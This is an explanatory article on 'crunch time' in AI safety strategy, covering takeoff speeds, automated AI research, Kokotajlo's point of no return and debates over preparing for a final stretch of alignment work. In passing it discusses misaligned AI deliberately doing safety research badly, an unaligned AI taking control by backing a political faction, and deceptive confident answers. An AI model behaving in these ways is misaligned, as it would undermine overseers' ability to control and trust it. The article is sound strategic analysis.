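# Crunch Time as a Planning Concept for the AI Transition

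## What crunch time means and what the idea assumes

In writing on AI safety strategy, "crunch time" means a short period when unusually many important decisions about advanced AI are made and people can still influence them. The phrase ordinarily means the last stretch before a deadline. Strategists borrowed it because many of them expect such a stretch late in the development of AI, when a month of work or a million dollars would change the outcome far more than at any other time. Some propose saving money, computing power and effort for that period, and their plans depend on this expectation being right.

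In a typical crunch-time scenario, the staff of a leading AI company notice that AI systems now do most of its research, including proposing experiments, writing code, running tests and checking one another's results. Models have improved more in the past two months than in the year before. None of them could yet overpower anyone, but if progress keeps accelerating, within a year the company will have systems that no human institution can reliably control. During that year, somebody has to decide whether to train the next model, how much of the AI workforce to move from making AI stronger to making it safer, what to tell the government, and whether to seek a deal with rivals. After that, human choices may matter little. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker known for her forecasts of AI progress, described a similar start to crunch time to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an interview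 podcast, and said the period that follows could plausibly last twelve months.

### The basic concepts

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its arrival is hard to date because the definition depends on its effect on society. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* stresses how uncertain the gaps are between creating such a system, deploying it and seeing society change. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligent system could therefore exist for months without changing society if it were confined to a laboratory.

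Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect takeoff to be quick. They point to the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one. But Go has fixed rules and an automatic score, and most work has neither, so the example is better evidence about speed in domains like Go than about speed in general.

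AI research may resemble Go more than most work does. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If the better systems then do the next round of research faster, progress can feed on itself and produce an intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase for an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while better chips need years of construction and manufacturing. A leading developer employs thousands of researchers. If AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, the computers one such developer already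 has could support the equivalent of millions of researchers.

A gradual takeoff is one without sudden jumps in capability. It may still be fast, since a curve can be both smooth and steep. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works through the mathematics of several growth curves that have no jumps. Suppose the capability of AI systems, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = k·A^p, where k and p are constants. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that in the model A goes to infinity at a definite date. Recent models have mostly neglected a family of curves that lie between these two. One of them, dA/dt = A·log A, eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

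Cotra gave a timeline for the smooth case in a November 2026 post, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. Suppose that AI has just doubled the pace of AI progress. At the new pace, she reckons, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to one year. Cotra expects progress to hit a ceiling before then, though one far above present systems. Ord's analysis gives another reason to doubt the later doublings. Growth can only become infinite in a finite time if the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop from better AI to better research and back, shrinks towards zero. Training a frontier model can currently take three months or more, so the later doublings would have to come largely from quicker changes to existing models, and Chan and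 colleagues find no direct evidence of how far such changes can go. A takeoff that took two years because of this would still be very fast.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the problem many people most want to use AI to work on during crunch time, but misalignment also complicates that work, because a misaligned AI system assigned to safety research would have a motive to do it badly.

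Leverage is how much a unit of work, money or influence changes the outcome at a given time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates leverage from probability. A planner should ask how likely a scenario is, and then how much a given strategy would achieve if it happened. Some people hold that an early arrival of human-level AI offers the most leverage, since few others will have prepared and the danger of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought replies that a later arrival allows more time to build up resources before the critical period. A funder could therefore think crunch time improbable and still reserve some money for it, if the leverage would be great enough.

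### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that crunch time is coming usually means that important decisions will come close together, that this period will be short, that people will recognize it while they are in it, and that some work is better done then than now. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

The argument that important decisions will bunch together starts from the automation of AI R&D. Every new model requires decisions about training, internal use and release, so if models arrive faster, the decisions do too. But the most important choices may already have been made, or may come in several separate clusters, or may gradually become rarer as people lose influence over events. Advanced AI also raises many questions besides alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists highly destructive technologies, concentrations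 of power, the standing of digital minds and the governance of space, among others, and warns that some windows of opportunity close early. There is no obvious reason why all of these questions should become critical in the same year.

How short the period would be depends on how much AI speeds up research and industry, and informed people disagree about that by a factor of a thousand or more. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, described forecasts ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points of economic growth a year to peak growth of more than 1,000% a year. Cotra attributes the disagreement to which period of history people look at. Sceptics point to the last 100 to 150 years, when growth in the leading economies stayed near 2% despite the arrival of electricity, radio and computers. People who expect acceleration look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up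 from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. They explain the rise by a feedback loop in which more people found more ideas and better ideas fed more people. They think AI systems and robots that could build more of themselves would create a similar loop without waiting for human births.

Some more direct evidence comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues draw on. The measure is scaled so that, after full automation, progress keeps a steady pace at 1 and accelerates above it. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the value stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But progress could be slowed because experiments need computing power,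 training runs take months, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. The estimates also rest on limited historical data. On this evidence, a crunch time of a year or two is a serious possibility, but it depends on these bottlenecks not slowing progress much.

Recognizing crunch time is harder. Companies use their best research systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before anyone outside noticed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected developers to keep the strongest research systems for internal use. Standard tests give limited warning because they can't measure further progress once models reach the top score. Cotra thinks the clearest sign would be a company observing that it was making discoveries faster than before, but she grants that this sign would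 come very late.

A very short crunch time would also be the hardest to recognise. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, people would probably not notice before it was too late. A transition that took thirty years would be too slow to call a crunch. Plans that rely on crunch time therefore suit transitions lasting from about six months to a few years.

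The case for postponing some work is that people in crunch time would have far more AI labour, meaning work done by AI systems, and would know much more about the systems they had to make safe. But this applies only to some tasks. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build however clever the designer is, and Cotra names them as something to start on now. Chan and colleagues make the same point about legal and institutional safeguards, which can take years to establish. Capabilities may also arrive in an unlucky order, with systems that excel at AI research but help little with biology or diplomacy. The extra labour would then not be the kind that people had been waiting for.

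A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Häggström holds that crunch time is already here, but he wants people to pull the emergency brakes almost at once, which leaves little room for work saved for later. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches human level, and they put their hope in an aggressive policy response. In the 2026 interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies were. Someone who sides with the academics could still believe that a handful of laws in the next few years will settle a great deal, and so expect decisions to be concentrated in a short period even without an intelligence explosion.

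### Three ways of fixing the period

Writers also differ over when crunch time begins and ends. Some define it by the calendar, as the last months or years before dangerous AI exists. This is the most intuitive definition, but applying it requires predicting when dangerous AI will arrive. Two funders who use this definition can disagree about whether to spend now if one expects dangerous AI in 2028 and the other in 2040. The end point is also unclear, because a developer may finish training a dangerous model well before releasing it.

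Others, including Cotra, define the period by capability and say it begins when AI automates AI research. An advantage of this definition is that outsiders could watch for the change if companies published the right figures. Chan and colleagues suggest the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Cotra wants to know the share of code changes that AI systems both mostly write and mostly review, since that would also show how much authority a company had handed over. But automation is gradual. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI systems completed 1% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Whether that counts as the start of crunch time depends on where one draws the line, and a line at full automation may leave very little time afterward.

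The remaining approach defines crunch time by decisions, as the period with the highest concentration of choices that matter and that somebody can still influence. The decision to found a particular AI company may have mattered enormously, but it does not qualify because nobody can influence it any more. This definition covers cases that the others miss, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can count future decisions or weigh them in advance. Crunch time may also differ from person to person. A legislator's might be one parliamentary session, and an engineer's might be the weeks before a large training run.

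In most scenarios the three versions of crunch time fall in roughly the same months, so people can use the phrase for years without noticing that they mean different things by it. But the dates can also be years apart. Suppose the leading powers sign a binding treaty on large training runs in 2028, AI systems automate AI research in 2031 anyway, and the treaty's limits delay dangerous AI until 2036. Crunch time was then 2028 for the diplomats, but it began in 2031 by capability and in about 2035 by the calendar. A fund that had promised to spend its reserves "in crunch time" would have three possible dates for doing so.

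### Crunch time and pivotal acts

Readers easily confuse crunch time with "pivotal act", another term from the same literature. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes a pivotal act as a single, large act that changes the world enough to move humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. In one hypothetical example, a developer has a tightly restricted AI scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at ten thousand times normal speed. In a few weeks, the researchers could do centuries of thinking about alignment.

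A pivotal act is thus a decisive step by one actor, and the term implies success. Crunch time is a period that may end well or badly, with or without a pivotal act. The essay favours changing course through many acts by many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but may call for less extreme risks. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider measures of this kind. Companies would report how far they had automated their research, auditors would work inside them, data-centre operators would prepare to pause particular workloads, and states would develop ways to verify one another's restraint. Thousands of people could take part in such a crunch time without any one of them settling the outcome.

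## 2014–2020: How a gradual takeoff could still contain a short decisive period

Saving work for a late period makes sense only if the work will be worth more then. Ord examined when that would be true in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He expected work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, to continue for decades. He named five factors that affect how the value of an hour of this work depends on when it is done. One favours waiting and four favour starting early.

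### Ord's five factors

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learns that some other risk was worse, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Her choice was not foolish, but it exposed her to more bad luck than necessary, because with ten more years of information she could have aimed the same effort better.

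Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is aimed in the right direction and redirecting it if not. It is more valuable early, because some of the effort spent before a change of direction is wasted. Self-improvement is also more valuable early. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation that becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse benefits for longer if the change comes early. Ord counts only improvements that last and take little effort to maintain.

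Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested at a few percent a year after inflation would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can do far better, and Ord thought an early hour of movement building might well yield a hundred hours of later work. But this growth levels off once the people most inclined to join have joined. A movement that grows too fast may also lose its original values or fall apart.

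The last factor, serial depth, concerns work that has to happen in sequence, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra workers do little to shorten the calendar time, or wall-clock time, that such a job takes. If making AI safe requires a long chain of discoveries, each resting on the one before, somebody has to start early. Ord was least sure about this factor. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

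Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the direct research on particular risks until later. Money, political influence and committed supporters are less affected by nearsightedness, because they can be directed to whatever the final steps prove to be. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These guesses weren't based on a model, and he asked for better ones. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the field, or give a young movement something concrete to gather around, but he valued this research mainly for its effect on later work.

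The advice depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. Ord took his date from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in which the median respondent gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. The median among the leading AI researchers in the sample was 2050. Those dates left 25 to 35 years to train recruits and let investments compound. If only three years were left, most of the hundred hours would arrive too late. The argument also holds without a crunch, because better information makes later work better aimed even if the danger is spread evenly over a century. Ord said that nobody should hoard research labour until the last possible year.

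Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, answered him from the same institute. Many people will have a chance to work on dangers that arrive late, he pointed out, but only those already at work can do anything about dangers that arrive soon. He compared two scenarios, one with human-level AI within 20 years and one with it 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it, so an extra unit of work is worth less the more others will do. Writing S for the soon problem and L for the later one, he put the relative value of extra work at

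v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work will prove, and r is all the resources the problem will ever receive. The median estimates he collected from colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Work on the soon problem therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though the scenario was much less likely. A second model, in which present work attracts further work, favoured the later problem by about half.

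A handful of colleagues supplied these numbers, and Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the answer. The most important estimate was the probability of his soon scenario, which ran to 2035, and opinion has since shifted towards that scenario. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that even people who are relatively sceptical of existential risk now often expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, within five or ten years. If his colleagues had thought the soon scenario twice as likely as the later one, with their other estimates unchanged, both models would have favoured work on the soon scenario, by factors of 30 and 6.

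### What Christiano meant by slow

Ord and Cotton-Barratt reasoned on a timescale of decades. Whether the last stretch might be short depends on the speed of takeoff, and for years the disagreement between two camps about that speed seemed simpler than it was. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published "Takeoff speeds", an essay defending what he called slow takeoff. He defined this as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce many of the essay's main passages in a long exchange about whether it was right.

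Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, the starting rate in Christiano's illustration, doubling takes about 23 years. His slow takeoff therefore begins with the world economy growing about six times that fast, and growth then speeds up further. Read literally, the definition allows as little as five years from the start of the first doubling to the end of the second, by which time output has quadrupled. Christiano called this slow only in comparison with a takeoff in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%.

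Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI should come first and should also have an enormous effect. If somebody could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed it, and profited in the meantime. Christiano thought the best counter-example was the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's yet achieves vastly more. But engineers will select AI systems for economic usefulness, which evolution never did with chimpanzees.

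Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the inference that similar technologies have similar effects. A nuclear reaction fizzles out if each neutron gives rise to 0.999 others, but keeps growing if each gives rise to 1.001. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's benefits out of the economic figures until a system was powerful enough to ignore the rules. His main forecast was that growth would stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ended. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, the two men also disagree about what people would notice. In his essay, Christiano expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and most people were probably alarmed. Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2017 that no fire alarm for advanced AI would ever sound, replied that governments had carried on almost as usual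 during the Covid pandemic.

Christiano once described his "slow" takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If that revolution took about 150 years, his takeoff would last between 18 months and 15 years, so even a "slow" takeoff could be short. A later LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objects that newcomers take the term to mean there will be extra time. It tentatively suggests that a smooth takeoff would bring superintelligence sooner, because AI would help build better AI throughout, whereas in the alternative nobody would apply AI seriously to AI research until near the end.

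Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how many years of physical technological progress, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, a software feedback loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and technologies that would have taken human scientists centuries follow within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the loop also needs robots and factories, which delays it and makes it visible earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years of science being automated. She suspects that most people who are unworried expect no takeoff at all. They have reason to doubt that there will be a crunch time, but one could occur on either the fast or the slow view.

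### From doublings to months

The point about smooth but rapid change can be put exactly. Suppose an AI capability doubles every d months. To get from one level, C₁, to a higher one, C₂, then takes

d × log₂(C₂/C₁) months,

which is the number of doublings between the two levels times the length of one doubling. An eightfold gap is three doublings. At a 12-month doubling time AI crosses it in 36 months, and at a 2-month doubling time in 6. Neither curve has a jump in it anywhere.

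A gradual takeoff can therefore pass quickly through the period that matters most to someone planning for crunch time. One candidate for that period runs from the first AI that is a real help with alignment research to the first that could overpower its developers. Nobody has measured the gap in capability between the two, but a later report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, estimates a related gap. It compares AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms). That is a little over 13 doublings, which would take more than 13 years if effective compute doubled once a year. In the median run of his simulation, they take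 three years, an average of less than three months per doubling.

The arithmetic does not show that decisions must be made during the interval. A government might set the conditions for crossing the second threshold two years before anyone reaches the first, leaving the six months for carrying out those rules. And if AI systems could overwhelm their developers before they could help much with alignment, there would be no interval.

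A faster takeoff can force some decisions to be made before the interval between the two thresholds begins. If the thresholds are 36 months apart, a legislature that needs nine months to pass a law can wait for the first and still finish more than two years before the second. If they are six months apart, it has to start before the first. Only people who can act within weeks, mostly company executives and a few officials with emergency powers, can make decisions during such a short interval. Everyone else has to do their part beforehand, so a faster takeoff makes preparation more urgent for them.

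### The point of no return

A planner using Christiano's definition would watch world output. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this was the wrong thing to watch. He was writing for people choosing careers, who tended to ask when AI would arrive and count back from that date. He told them to count back from the point of no return, the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before world output doubled in four years, and before anyone deployed a superhuman system.

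In the first of his three examples, a developer has a superhuman AI agent confined to its own computers and has no idea how to align it. Rivals will soon have their own, and the developer has no time to persuade them of the danger. Conquest might still take years, but the outcome is already settled.

In the second example, no system is superhuman, but weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and started a slow takeoff. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. Political opposition is too strong for anyone to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power, because so many people are making money from it. Those who worry about the risk wish they had built a political movement while opposition was weaker. In the third, AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have wrecked public reasoning. Every question has become tribal, and the factions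 with the most data and money hold the attention of governments and AI companies. The community working on AI risk may itself have broken up or lost its ability to tell good plans from bad ones.

Kokotajlo credited Ord with the same thought about existential risk in general. The effects of climate change, for example, lag so far behind their causes that the time to act may pass long before the damage appears. Ord's later writing on AI timelines uses a similar test. He dates transformative AI to roughly the point when AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, because he thinks plans completed after that are likely to be badly disrupted.

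On 29 December 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) challenged Christiano's measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, though perhaps from different ones and with different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs, and somebody has to design products and build factories. But one very capable system, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run, might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico, and an unaligned AI might need even less time, because its opponents in 2020 were a small group of researchers and bloggers, and it would only have to encourage the authorities to keep ignoring them.

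His historical evidence was the growth of the European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and there was little anyone else could do to reverse this. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not accelerate much until about 1850. This is good evidence that a people can lose control of its future while the economic figures look normal, but the loss was spread over two centuries or more, so it does little to support the idea of a short decisive period.

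Kokotajlo allowed that the point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He was more confident that growth is a noisy guide to when that point arrives, which is what planners care about. By his account, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products can have such short development cycles that companies could deploy one generation, and feel its economic effects, before a substantially better one existed. A fund that waits for growth statistics to rise before spending its reserve would be in time if Christiano is right, but might be years late if Kokotajlo is.

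### Whether there is a date at all

A reader of Kokotajlo's post on the forum LessWrong objected to the idea of dating the point of no return. A takeover would be a physical event that a historian could date, but when it becomes too late to prevent one depends on what somebody is able to do about it. The reader compared this to catching a falling ball with a net. A one-kilogram ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can stop 49 units will catch it at any time in the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong will catch it at any time in the first ten. Nobody can say when it became too late to catch the ball until somebody specifies the net. By the same reasoning, the safety staff of an AI company could be past their point of no return while a president who can order data centres to shut down is not.

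The reader also argued that influence over AI probably declines gradually, over many events, so no single one deserves to be called the moment when everything went wrong. A date could at best approximate this process. On this view, people who are pessimistic about alignment should think that most of the influence was already gone. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem.

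Kokotajlo had already granted part of this. His post ends by allowing that influence might fade over several years and that the fading might have begun years earlier, and the December essay repeats that the point of no return would probably not be a literal day. In the discussion, he agreed that it is always relative to some person or group. But he excluded past losses and measured from the influence people have at present, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. This definition answers the examples of OpenAI and Wiener and keeps the idea usable for someone choosing a career. It does not show that the remaining influence will disappear quickly, which a short decisive period requires.

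Another commenter on the same post argued that people have slightly less influence over the outcome each year but know more about how to use it. The second change is the easing of the nearsightedness Ord described. Leverage depends on both. Suppose influence halves every two years, while better information makes each unit of work twice as useful every year. Leverage then rises by about 41% a year, and it is better to wait. If information improved the usefulness of work by only 20% a year, leverage would fall by about 15% a year, and it would be better to act at once. At steady rates like these, leverage only rises or only falls, so a crunch, in which leverage is higher than in the months before and after, would require the rates to change.

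A peak appears only if one of the rates changes, for instance if influence declines slowly for years and then falls sharply once AI systems run most of the research. Kokotajlo's first example has such a change when a developer finishes a system it cannot align and rivals are close behind. In his second, influence shrinks a little with every firm that comes to depend on AI, and there is no obvious point where the rate changes. Later writers discussed this process as gradual disempowerment.

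## 2021–2023: Preparing for a final stretch of safety work, and the case against waiting for it

If safety work is most valuable late in the AI transition, the people doing it then will have little time to prepare. In a 2021 LessWrong post, "How do we prepare for final crunch time?", Eli Tyre asked what they could do beforehand. He began with a claim he sometimes heard, that researchers will do most alignment work in the last few years or months, on systems close to the dangerous ones. This is a stronger version of Ord's point about nearsightedness. People who said this usually concluded that present research matters mainly as groundwork for later research. Tyre accepted the premise for the sake of argument, but replied that besides research results, the people working at the end will need skills, good working habits and jobs in the right places, all of which take time to acquire.

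Tyre wrote "final" because Yudkowsky had already said that humanity was in crunch time, and Tyre himself used "crunch time" for the whole century. Readers dropped "final". Tyre later wished he had called the period the "AI endgame", although he thought "crunch time" better conveyed people frantically trying to hack together a passable solution.

### What the late workers would need

Tyre expected alignment research to become less abstract near the end. In 2021 it was mostly abstract, partly because of a worry about patches. If trainers block a bad behaviour they have seen, a capable system may switch to the most similar unblocked behaviour that serves the same goal. Some researchers therefore wanted a theory of intelligence first, ideally with proofs. The work was also abstract because there were no powerful systems to experiment on. Near the end, researchers would have models built along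 the same lines as the ones they must align and capable enough to fail in realistic ways. The worry about patches might remain, but Tyre thought that theory often follows practical engineering, so tinkering could still be a good way to reach it.

Tyre imagined a laboratory where researchers could quickly assemble many AI designs, train them in different ways and inspect the results with interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model. Another AI would watch the experiments and look for general principles, and a theorem prover would turn those principles into exact criteria for judging a design. Working there would be very different from writing papers on decision theory. He wanted people to forecast what the work would be like and start practising for it.

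The first item on Tyre's list of preparations is access, meaning that alignment researchers should be working with the most advanced systems, in positions where their findings can influence what companies deploy. This is probably the most contentious item, since the surest way to get access is to join a leading developer, and someone who thinks developers are moving too fast may not want to help one.

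Tyre also wanted people to study relevant subjects before crunch time, so that they wouldn't have to spend it studying. He recommended machine learning, interpretability and the mathematics of intelligence, and suggested neuroscience, computer security and geopolitics as less obvious candidates. He also wanted research teams to get better at research, for instance at noticing early that a line of work is going nowhere.

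Tyre also proposed that researchers spend a week or a month each year working as productively as they can, regardless of cost, to learn which expensive aids are worth having. His example was a paid companion who is always available to talk problems through. People who believe that the future depends on them will be tempted to work until the extra hours do harm, or to rest only enough to keep going. Tyre therefore wanted each researcher to experiment with rest as well, and to find in advance the amount that produces the most work in total.

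New AI tools might arrive once a month or faster during crunch time, and a team that could use each one immediately would have a large advantage. Tyre suggested competitive games in which players must exploit an unfamiliar tool, and full-time staff who would turn each new development into a working routine and teach it to the researchers. His last concern was steadiness, because he feared that a few hundred people who felt responsible for everyone's future would escape into denial, mania or depression. He did not know how to train the necessary courage, and offered meditation and exposure to real danger only as guesses.

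Most of these preparations are what Ord called self-improvement and would be worth making even if no final stretch came. Tyre called the post a brainstorm and offered no evidence that practised sprints or tool games work.

### Drills, reserves and a declaration

Commenters added preparations for a whole community. One reported that people at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had discussed holding fire drills but never did. For a day or a week, the staff would pretend that DeepMind had just announced a system able to pass the Turing test, with a public demonstration a week away, two journalists asking for interviews and an emergency meeting that evening. In a "snap drill", a team would suddenly treat its goals for the next two months as due in a week and see how much it could get done. The same commenter wanted an official list of known safety problems, so that when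 a developer argued that its system was safe, anyone could check which problems the argument had left out.

Another commenter thought that some people have better things to do than alignment at present but would make it their main work once crunch time began. Somebody should know who they are, what they can do, and how to call on them. A further commenter cited BioNTech, which had been working on cancer before it developed a Covid vaccine, as evidence that outsiders can change direction quickly. BioNTech already had a suitable technology, so the example favours recruiting people whose present work is close to what the emergency will require.

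A reserve of this kind needs a signal to start work, and the commenter who proposed it asked in what situations crunch time should be declared, who would decide, how far in advance, whether there should be several levels of alert, and whether a declaration would attract unwanted attention. If people didn't agree on the answers beforehand, they might spend much of the available time arguing about whether crunch time had begun. Nobody in the discussion proposed a person or body to decide.

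### Starting the endgame sooner

If late safety work is so much better than early work, reaching the late period quickly can seem sensible. Sotala (2022) made a case for this in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*. He had given up research on AI strategy because everything in it depended on what the eventual systems would be like, which he could not know. Language models had since given alignment researchers something concrete to study. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave confident answers on subjects it had no information about, which researchers could study as a simple form of deception. Sotala argued that delaying capabilities research might lead to a sudden spurt later, helped by better hardware and neuroscience, that would leave no time to learn from each step. Doing the research now, he argued, would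 lengthen the period in which good alignment research is possible.

A commenter on his post asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on the problem, with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year with the right AI is worth k ordinary years, the first option is worth 8 + 2k ordinary years and the second 6k, so the shorter schedule is better if k is greater than 2, which is not a demanding condition. But this calculation treats years as interchangeable, and a chain of discoveries that needs eight calendar years would fit only into the longer schedule.

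Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could choose the second option, because speeding up capabilities research would bring forward the end of the final stretch as well as its start. If people brought everything forward by six years, they would have four years left, still with only two of them spent with the right systems. Those four years are worth 2 + 2k, six ordinary years less than the original schedule whatever k is. Byrnes compared this to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work.

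Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, used the same comparison against what he called the first of two bad arguments. This argument holds that endgame safety work is so important that the endgame should begin as soon as possible. By endgame safety he meant the work people do once they have, or nearly have, algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. He agreed that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can check unwritten code for bugs, but people can still do it later. When fellow safety researchers asked him how he thought future AI would be built, he declined to answer, because a correct answer might speed up its development. He thought they could plan for each possible answer in the meantime, or wait until somebody published the right one.

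A commenter objected that hardly anyone believes this argument. Sotala had claimed that early capabilities research lengthens the useful period, which is quite different from recommending hibernation. The commenter warned that refuting a position few people held would mostly make readers who already agreed with Byrnes think their opponents were stupid. Byrnes maintained that he had seen the bad argument many times, including in another comment on the same post. But he regretted his snarky tone, and he moved a stronger version of the argument from a footnote into the main text. In that version, endgame safety is the main thing to think about and is more likely to succeed if it happens sooner, so people should bring it about soon.

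Byrnes rejected the first step and thought the second was fragile. The first step usually rests on the idea of a computing overhang. If algorithms for human-level AI arrive late, a large stock of chips will be ready to run them and progress will be abrupt, whereas if they arrive early, a shortage of chips will slow progress. Byrnes believed that the overhang was already massive, so starting sooner would no longer help. He also thought the argument required guessing which obstacles would matter and in what order. Sotala counted neuroscience among the things that would shorten the endgame if capabilities research waited, but one could equally say that more neuroscience now would start the endgame sooner, and Sotala wanted an earlier start.

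Another commenter supported the second step without mentioning chips. Three companies had the most powerful models in early 2023, and one of them, Anthropic, put safety first. If AI systems began to do most research right away, perhaps a third of their work would go to safety. After two years, five more companies with little interest in safety might have caught up, and the share would fall to an eighth. These numbers are illustrative. An eighth of a much larger total could also be more work than a third of a small one. Still, this is a better reason for haste than the bad argument, because it is based on a specific way that delay could make things worse.

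### Why late researchers might be worse placed

The second bad argument Byrnes described, which is much more popular, is that the field should, other things being equal, move resources from present research to endgame research, because endgame researchers will know how AGI works and will have test results from early versions of it. This argument bases a policy on Ord's point about nearsightedness. Byrnes accepted that late researchers will have some advantages, but he also listed their disadvantages.

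The first is race pressure. If careful developers do not deploy AGI soon, somebody less careful probably will. Byrnes also expected delay to become harder, because by then many powerful actors around the world would believe a sprint to AGI was feasible.

Researchers in the final stretch will also have to do work that extra staff can't speed up. Byrnes thought this especially true of conceptual research, in which people try to become less confused about what the problem is. Even when they succeed, they may need years to refine the arguments, gather evidence, work out how to teach the ideas and persuade everyone else. General acceptance of evolution and plate tectonics seems to have required some of the opponents to die. Byrnes's current examples were Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the brain, who had both known the arguments about AGI safety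 for years and still rejected them. A commenter felt that Byrnes was dismissing Hawkins too quickly, and Byrnes acknowledged that Hawkins had written extensively in defence of his position. Whichever of them is right, years of argument had not produced agreement, and an endgame of a few months would leave much less time to reach it.

Complex research tools take time to design, build, test and debug. This reason not to wait has weakened since 2023, because AI systems can now do much of the programming, but researchers still have to use a tool to learn whether it measures what they think it does. A field that hires in a hurry also has to take people who know less or need long training. Byrnes pointed out that spending on research and teaching now eases this problem later, because more people will already know something about the subject.

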